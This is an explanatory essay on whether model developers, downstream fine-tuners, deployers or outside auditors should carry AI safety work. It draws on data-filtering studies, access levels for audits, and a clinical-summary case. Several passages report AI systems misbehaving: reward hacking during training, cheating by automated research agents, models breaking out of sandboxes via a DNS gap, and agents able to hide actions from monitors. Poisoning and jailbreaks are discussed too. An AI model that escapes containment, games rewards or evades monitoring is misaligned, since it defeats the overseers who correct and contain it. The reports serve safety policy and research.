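# Who must do AI safety work: model developers, downstream fine-tuners or outside auditors

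## Who builds, adapts, deploys and checks an AI model

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or answering questions about an image. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many firms therefore build their products on a model that another organisation trained, either adapting it first or using it as it is. A chatbot in a bank or a hospital may contain the work of several organisations, and people disagree about which of them should keep it safe.

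The *developer* is the organisation that trains the original model. A *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further for its own purpose. A *deployer* puts a model, modified or not, into a product or service. Fine-tuners and deployers are both *downstream firms*. An *outside assessor* is independent of the developer and tests models or audits a company's safety practices. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 and deploys it in ChatGPT. The boundary between developer and fine-tuner is blurry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a firm as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of someone else's, and statutes define the boundary in different ways.

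### From raw data to a product in use

Work on a model begins when developers and data workers gather material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer trains the model on this material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This sets the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. In post-training, staff shape the model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and they keep testing it until the results meet their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes these stages, notes that different developers sometimes carry out different ones.

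The developer may use the finished model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know little about this internal use. The developer can release the model through an API, a service that lets customers send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

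Fine-tuning through an API is a joint effort. The developer supplies the base model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise from its own field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that used proprietary legal data to turn OpenAI models into assistants for attorneys. The customer learns little about the training itself. OpenAI's documentation page *Create fine-tuning job* describes a request that names a model and a dataset, and a response that contains the job's status and, once the job finishes, the name of the new model. With open weights, the fine-tuner controls the training, and the developer may never learn of it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built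 it, and that the developer need not know who fine-tunes it or why.

Customers can also fine-tune a model through an API only as long as its developer allows it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page states that OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and that active customers can no longer start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

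The deployer writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question, and may connect the model to documents, tools and filters. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the developer instructs the model to be a helpful assistant, and the deployer adds that it should provide healthy recipes. The developer may not know all the model's applications, the deployer may not know its limitations, and users often don't know that the other two have given it instructions. After launch, developers and deployers collect feedback and fix problems.

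### Four kinds of safety work

There are four kinds of safety work. The first builds safe behaviour into the model by filtering its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. The second measures risk by having testers run standard question sets, try to provoke bad outputs (*red-teaming*) or study the model's internals. The third limits harm in use by restricting the model's tools, having a person approve each result or adding a *guard model*, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. The fourth responds to incidents by working out what happened, stopping it and fixing the cause.

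These jobs fall naturally to different parties. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, names a primary actor for each safety measure on open-weight models, and usually a secondary one. Developers have the primary role in filtering training data, with support from fine-tuners, and in safety evaluation, with support from fine-tuners and application builders. Fine-tuners and application builders are primarily responsible for filters and output restrictions for a particular use. The guidance is a negotiated recommendation and includes no measurements of who does each job best, but the split follows what each party has access to.

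| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it knows about actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, internal activity, training data, code, its own test results | Training data, training, weights, and filters on its own service; it cannot recall open weights | Traffic on its own service, often without the purpose or the consequences; very little about downloaded copies |
| Fine-tuner through an API | Its own dataset, the job's status, the new model's outputs | Behaviour, through its dataset and prompts, within the developer's limits | Its own field and customers |
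| Fine-tuner of open weights | Weights and internal activity, but usually not the original training data | The weights themselves, including whatever safety training they hold | Its own uses; little about copies it passes on |
| Deployer | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, tool calls, outputs | Prompts, filters, tools, human review, and whether the product stays on sale | The most: real inputs, complaints and consequences |
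| Outside assessor | The public product, plus whatever a company agrees to show | Nothing directly; it can report and recommend | Little, unless a company shares its logs |

Each row describes a role, so a hospital that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own computers has two roles and sees much more than an ordinary deployer.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which what each party can find out depends on its access to the system. A financial advice firm deploys another company's model as an assistant that can execute transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match up its logs, prompts and retrieved documents and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot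 inspect the model. The developer can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set caused the behaviour. A regulator who investigates afterwards with access only to inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and can defend the conclusion with much less confidence.

### Four levels of access

Outside assessors commonly face the same difficulty as the regulator, and researchers describe it with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four levels of access.

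With *black-box access*, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to test whether a medical summary changes when only the patient's recorded sex changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this kind of testing as an advantage of AI systems over human decision-makers, because anyone can query a model repeatedly, whereas an auditor who suspects a firm's staff of discriminating in hiring cannot easily give them the same case again and again.

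*Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An assessor could then check whether a model that wrote "moderate" gave "severe" almost as high a probability.

*White-box access* lets an assessor inspect a model's weights and its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. The assessor can also fine-tune the model to test whether its trained refusals hide a dangerous capability.

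*Outside-the-box access* covers training data, code, documents, logs and accounts from staff. Auditors can use it to find out whether the questions in a safety test were already in the training data, or whether the developer's own tests revealed a fault before release.

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three levels. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, an assessor with only the documents cannot query the model, and one with only the weights cannot examine the training data.

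Researchers use the terms for levels of access differently, which matters when comparing audits. The definitions by Casper and colleagues do not mention the reasoning that some models write out before answering. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places this reasoning under black-box access, and treats information about the model and time to test it as separate questions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the access a deployer has, which includes logs and prompts but not the model's internals. This is closer to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. How much more an assessor finds at each level is an empirical question.

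### A model that summarises clinical notes

Suppose a company takes a general model, fine-tunes it through an API to summarise physicians' clinical notes, and sells the result to hospitals. A physician about to see a patient then reads a half-page summary instead of forty pages of notes.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians at UC San Diego Health try a closely related product, a summariser inside the record system sold by Epic, a health-software company. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. Reviewers sorted the physicians' free-text comments on 147 summaries and counted 71 favourable remarks, 46 complaints of missing information, 27 of technical limits such as a cap on text length, 20 of confusing content and 5 of invented or wrong content. The study covered ten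 physicians, one health system and a model version from March 2023, so the kinds of fault it found are more useful than the counts, which are a poor guide to the error rates of current tools.

One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had summarised mentioned it. To spot such an omission, a reader needs the original notes and must know that a transplant matters. Omissions were also more common than inventions in a much larger count by Asgari and colleagues, reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found inventions in 1.47 percent of them, while the omission rate was 3.45 percent.

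Other faults at San Diego showed up only when the tool was used with real charts in real clinics. It was built on the original GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 *tokens* (the short pieces into which a model divides text) for input and output together, and in one case only two notes fitted. Emergency physicians and primary-care physicians look for different things in a record, but the tool used the same prompt for both. GPT-4's developer knew how much text the model could take, but testing the model by itself would not have shown how few of a patient's notes would fit or that two specialties shared a prompt. Even the software vendor could miss some faults, since physicians sometimes gave a summary a positive rating on the vendor's form and then criticised it in their own words. So the faults that only the downstream side can notice are mostly mismatches between the summary and the record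 or between the tool and the clinic.

Only the developer can do some safety work, starting with checking the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, examines what happens when someone plants medical misinformation in that data. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The note-summarising company might catch an occasional false statement about a drug, but it could not trace the statement to a planted web page because it has never seen the data. Starting from open weights usually wouldn't give it access to the data either. An API customer also depends on the developer to learn that the model behind the service has changed. The developer can also see whether customers in unrelated trades are reporting the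 same fault.

Some faults fit neither list. One San Diego physician noticed that a cardiology note recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, but the summary called it moderate. Catching the error required a physician with access to the chart. If such a tool were fine-tuned, explaining the error could also require the developer's help, because it might come from the base model, the company's training examples or the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that once a firm has fine-tuned or integrated a model, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts to decide who is responsible for which behaviour.

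### What "must" can mean

The claim that developers must do the safety work can mean three things. The first is that *only they can do it*, which is plainly true of some tasks, such as filtering the data before pretraining. The second is that *they are best placed to do it*, because they know more, can act earlier or can do it at lower cost. A hospital could hire chemists to probe a model for knowledge of nerve agents, but the developer can do this once on behalf of all its customers. The third is that *they have a duty to do it*, and should answer to a regulator or a court if they don't.

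People easily confuse these meanings. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes ability from duty. It accepts that developers "may be best positioned to manage certain risks", but holds that both developers and deployers "should be accountable". The party with the duty need not be the one best able to do the work. In product liability, as Wang and colleagues note, every party in the chain of sale is liable to an injured person, and the court leaves them to sort out who ultimately pays. A rule could also give the developer a duty that an outside assessor carries out.

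Only the clinical-notes company and its hospitals can compare a summary with the record behind it. The table of parties does not determine whether they also have a duty to answer for an error that began in the developer's training data.

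## The case for leaving safety work to the original developer

The case for leaving safety work to the original developer starts with its exclusive access to things like the training data. Some safety measures are possible only during training, and the developer knows more about the model than anyone else does. A fix to the original model also reaches every product that other firms build on it. Finally, some harm occurs before any downstream firm has the model.

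### Safety measures in pretraining

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but by then the model has already learned the dangerous material. The material stays in the weights, and later fine-tuning can make the model produce it. Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning the material at all.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword list let through any document with fewer than two suspect terms, which covered more than 91 percent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then read the rest and removed those that were actually about the dangerous topics. The strictest version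 skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list caught, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the documents in a shorter final phase. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking about "proxy" knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless but close to the dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other choices. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

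The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on those topics, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly disabled the post-training safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

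An attack of that size is still small, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the proxy dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer. The model could use the passage, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer had removed. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering seems to do little about harmful tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share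 of documents, but not for general dispositions. These results come from small models without chat training, tested on multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a leading system.

Adding text may improve a model's dispositions more than removing text does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also trained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied how much the training data discussed the behaviour of AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent, and adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised them. Post-training weakened both effects without erasing them. But when O'Brien and colleagues tried to overwrite knowledge by adding documents full of false biology, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

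Developers have begun to use such methods on large models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "pre-training interventions" among the alignment work behind Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but does not describe them. A downstream firm cannot add this kind of measure to a finished model. It would have to pretrain its own model, which would make it a developer.

### Post-training is open to more people

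Post-training also happens before release, but people outside the developer can do much of it if they have the weights. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme published in August, shows how little this work can require. Its "automated alignment researchers", AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on fixing ten known failures one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), revealing private information, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

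For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it and posted the result for the other agents to see. Its score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method that left even one benchmark without improvement scored zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

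The leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23.3 and 29.4 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which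 inflates it. Through monitoring, they also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

The main experiments needed no special relationship with a developer. The target models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, and anyone could download them. Each method got about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips and the other models that supervised the work. A university or a medium-sized fine-tuner could afford that.

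One experiment did need a developer's help. Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early, unreleased *checkpoint* of Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent could only write training data, which a customer also supplies when fine-tuning through an API, but an outsider would not have had the checkpoint.

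So the work that only the developer can do is limited to pretraining and to post-training on weights that nobody else has. The automated method also depends on someone first identifying a failure and building a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be new in the most capable models, and a developer is likely to encounter those first.

### What a developer can learn about its model

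A developer can watch a model change during training and go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. This is *reward hacking*, getting the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the practice tasks and resumed from an earlier copy that did not yet have the habit.

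A customer might have noticed the odd comments after release, but could not have linked them to particular practice tasks or undone the training.

Developers can also test their explanations for a model's bad behavior. Anthropic suspected that reward hacking had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. To test this, it trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded it for doing so. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The result supports Anthropic's suspicion but does not prove that reward hacking caused the real incidents. An outsider would need both the practice tasks and the model's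 weights to repeat the experiment.

Still, a developer can miss serious problems even with the best access to a model. In a later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution.

### One fix for many products

When a developer improves a model's safety training, every firm that builds on the model benefits. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but a customer who switches to Astra gets whatever improvement there is without hiring a security team.

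A developer that runs its own service can also connect events that look harmless separately. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, and examines a wider context when monitoring high-risk users for abuse. A firm that sees only its own customers cannot follow someone who spreads an attack across several products.

This argument is much weaker for open-weight models because a corrected version does not replace the copies already in use, and fine-tuners can weaken the safety training in any version.

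A developer's mistakes also reach every product built on its model. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, including some that were broken and some that a model could cheat on. A downstream firm inherits the effects of such a task but cannot remove the task from the training, so the developer's checks matter more as more firms depend on one model.

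### Harm before release

Safety work in a product cannot prevent harm from a model that is not yet in any product. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved a pre-release model that OpenAI (2026) describes as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI also observed that a new model in internal use often looked for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met such a barrier.

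On September 20, 2026, another internal research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

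OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes earlier pauses, and Anthropic stopped some of its work in the same period.

| Dates in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | When it resumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks | OpenAI |
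| Until August 28 | OpenAI | A large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | August 28, under new security requirements | OpenAI |
| After July 30 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Evaluations and most of the training by August 31; some high-risk tasks stayed on hold | Anthropic |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | After 11 days | The Tribune |

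Anthropic delayed for longer, and no incident prompted it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

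Only the developer could make these decisions. Customers did not have the models and may not have known that they existed. An outside assessor could have recommended a pause, and a regulator with the authority could have ordered one, but the developer's staff would still have had to stop the training. Similarly, only the developer can monitor a model as it trains. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models, and it estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

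Other parties can still cause or prevent harm before release. The three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30 took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. Afterwards it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models without these safeguards to check the sandbox first and monitor each run live. The developer decides who receives such a model, but the evaluator shares responsibility for containing it.

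### Uses that a developer cannot foresee

A developer cannot know every purpose that a general-purpose model will serve. It may miss a harm that arises only in one setting, such as a summary that leaves out a transplant assessment, or block something that a legitimate user needs. A public-health laboratory and a would-be attacker, for example, may ask the same question about a virus. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text so that less of the dangerous kind would get through, and did not try to settle which biological knowledge is acceptable for whom.

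OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no direct connection to security, and that they will cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. To address this, it plans to give a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more defenders.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for data filtering. A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, which is a weakness but also means the company running the model could connect it to a restricted database for users it trusts. The developer would then not need to foresee every legitimate use of the knowledge, though someone closer to the user would have to decide who qualifies. This works only while the company controls the service, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight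 model can supply the information themselves.

The objection is therefore strong where harm depends on the setting, as with the clinical summaries, but weak against measures aimed at dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as a model escaping from its training environment.

### Whether the developer will do the work

The 2026 pauses are evidence that developers sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the companies themselves chose when to stop and restart.

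Before the July breach, OpenAI could have monitored every training run in which a model used tools, but it concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty practice tasks, but its human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, which left those tasks in training too long. Anthropic also reviewed most evaluations only by sampling records afterwards. Both companies had the necessary access and admitted these gaps themselves.

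A voluntary promise is also easy to change. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that sets the length of its own delays loses money while they last. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted in November is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, and UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

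Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has done the work. A 2025 review by O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had said they filtered dangerous material from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Repairs can be just as hard to confirm. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

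Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough either. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he also called for federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. He wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test the models, and a regulator with the power to block a release. Under his proposal, the developer would still do much of the safety work but would be legally required to do it.

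## The case for placing safety work on the firms that adapt and deploy models

The first argument for placing safety work on downstream firms is that they know more than the developer about how a model's outputs will be used. An output that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another, so nobody can fully judge it by studying the model alone. If a summary omits a kidney-transplant assessment, the omission makes no difference to a clerk who needs the date of a patient's last visit, but it could mislead a physician choosing a drug. The clinical-notes company and its hospitals know who reads the summaries, and the developer usually doesn't.

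### Safety depends on context

The point also applies to AI systems other than language models. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without its context. The paper suggests that simpler models that engineers can analyse may work better in many safety-critical settings. A hospital would have to make that choice itself, however much safety work the developer had done.

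The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter. Their main example is phishing, where an email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that refused all such emails would also have to refuse ordinary business emails.

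Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. They also argue that most questions from someone developing a biological weapon would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could be sure of not helping only if its model refused all bioengineering questions.

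Certainty is a very high standard, though. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested made some dangerous knowledge harder to recover without blocking whole fields of legitimate work, even though it didn't make misuse impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nude images, and they consider that tradeoff worthwhile. A blanket refusal may therefore make sense even when the model lacks context, provided it hinders legitimate users little, as with nude images, rather than a great deal, as it would with emails.

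Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that red-teaming and safety training are useful but insufficient. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put more weight on hard limits on a model's behaviour that hold in every context. They want developers to treat these limits as a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and preference. They propose controls on the training data, the weights and the deployed system.

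Defences outside the model may still be the job of someone other than the deployer. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which protect people whichever model wrote the message. They also want anyone who hosts a model, often its developer, to monitor for misuse, because a reviewer who can see hundreds of requests from one account has more evidence than a model has from a single request. They add that developers have a moral responsibility to bear part of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones.

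The two have since turned this into a broader policy. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the main response to catastrophic risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) contrasts defences spread across society with attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which depend on a single chokepoint. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, the pair's view that people can keep advanced AI safe by controlling it even if its aims are wrong. That dispute concerns AI systems that cause harm on their own, and the 2024 essay doesn't settle it because it is mainly about misuse.

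### Regulating use and leaving development alone

Some advocates conclude from the argument about context that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the building of models alone. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank at the non-profit Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told NTIA that regulators should focus on *operators*, the parties that deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. Under its proposal, an operator would have to show that it could check whether its system worked as intended and correct harmful results. Penalties would rise with intent and harm, so a harmless mistake would bring little or no penalty.

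The Center gives the example of a bus-scheduling algorithm that MIT researchers built for Boston's public schools in 2018. Its schedule cut 50 of 650 buses and distributed the better school start times more fairly across racial groups. Parents protested, partly because some young children would have had to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and the district dropped the plan. The algorithm worked as its designers intended. The trouble came from how much the district tried to change at once, which no test of the algorithm alone would have revealed.

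The Center first made this recommendation in 2018, before companies commonly built products on general-purpose models. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has since made a similar argument about those models in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). The firm backs AI startups, so it has a financial interest in light rules for companies that build models. Perault is its head of AI policy (Marketplace, *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, 2025).

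Perault mainly argues that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and a rule about how engineers train models does not change that. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and money to enforce existing law. He also argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while startups cannot, so rules on development would leave consumers with fewer choices. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues add that such rules are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete, and that uncertainty about them already discourages open-source releases. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) stress that startups and researchers depend on open models because they are cheap and easy to modify.

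Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who uses a hammer as a weapon, but it doesn't separately regulate how companies make hammers. The comparison leaves out product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay if a defective hammer's head flies off. A model that invents a diagnosis when a physician uses it as intended resembles the defective hammer more than the hammer used as a weapon.

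a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it now also proposes that a federal office test models for national-security risks, such as help with chemical weapons or an ability to evade human control. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to disclose each model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms, and the period its training data covers. A hospital would not learn from these disclosures how the model had performed in safety tests. From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* also opposes broad rules and would limit regulation to training data and deployment to end users, but the developer controls the pretraining data.

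### Testing the whole application

A general safety evaluation tests the bare model, while *application-level testing* tests the finished product, with its prompts, documents, filters and tools in place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from these components because they all shape its behaviour.

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe how GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. The team first listed the harms that mattered for its own products: undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice and political content. It chose these because people may give a government chatbot's advice special authority and expect it to be apolitical. Other firms may have different priorities. A maker of aerospace parts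 may worry more about wrong technical details than about hateful language, while the maker of a companion chatbot may worry more about hateful language.

The team then wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 harder ones. Testers sent prompts to each application as a whole and used a language model to judge the answers. The resulting score is simple:

safety score = safe responses / all test prompts

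The two chatbots gave notably different results because their configurations and contexts differed. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks in time for the teams to address them before launch. They also warn that risks can remain even after a perfect score, and that a chatbot with a poor score can still be launched if a safeguard outside the model, such as a login requirement, reduces the danger.

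This score would not suit the clinical-notes company without changes. GovTech often treats a refusal as a sign of safety, so a summariser that refused to summarise any chart could score perfectly. Goh and colleagues say that usefulness needs a separate test, but safety and usefulness overlap in a clinical summary, because leaving out an important fact is dangerous.

The company could build its test set from patient charts with the identifying details removed. Before seeing the product's summary of each chart, clinicians would list the facts that a summary must contain. The cases below are illustrative, and several are based on faults that physicians found in San Diego.

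| Test case | What counts as a failure | Why a test of the bare model could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One note in a long chart mentions a transplant assessment | The summary omits it | The tester has no list of the facts this reader needs |
| The chart is too long for the product | The product drops notes without warning | The product's software selects the notes before the model receives them |
| A cardiology note records severe aortic stenosis | The summary calls it moderate | A medical exam tests knowledge of the disease, not accuracy about this patient |
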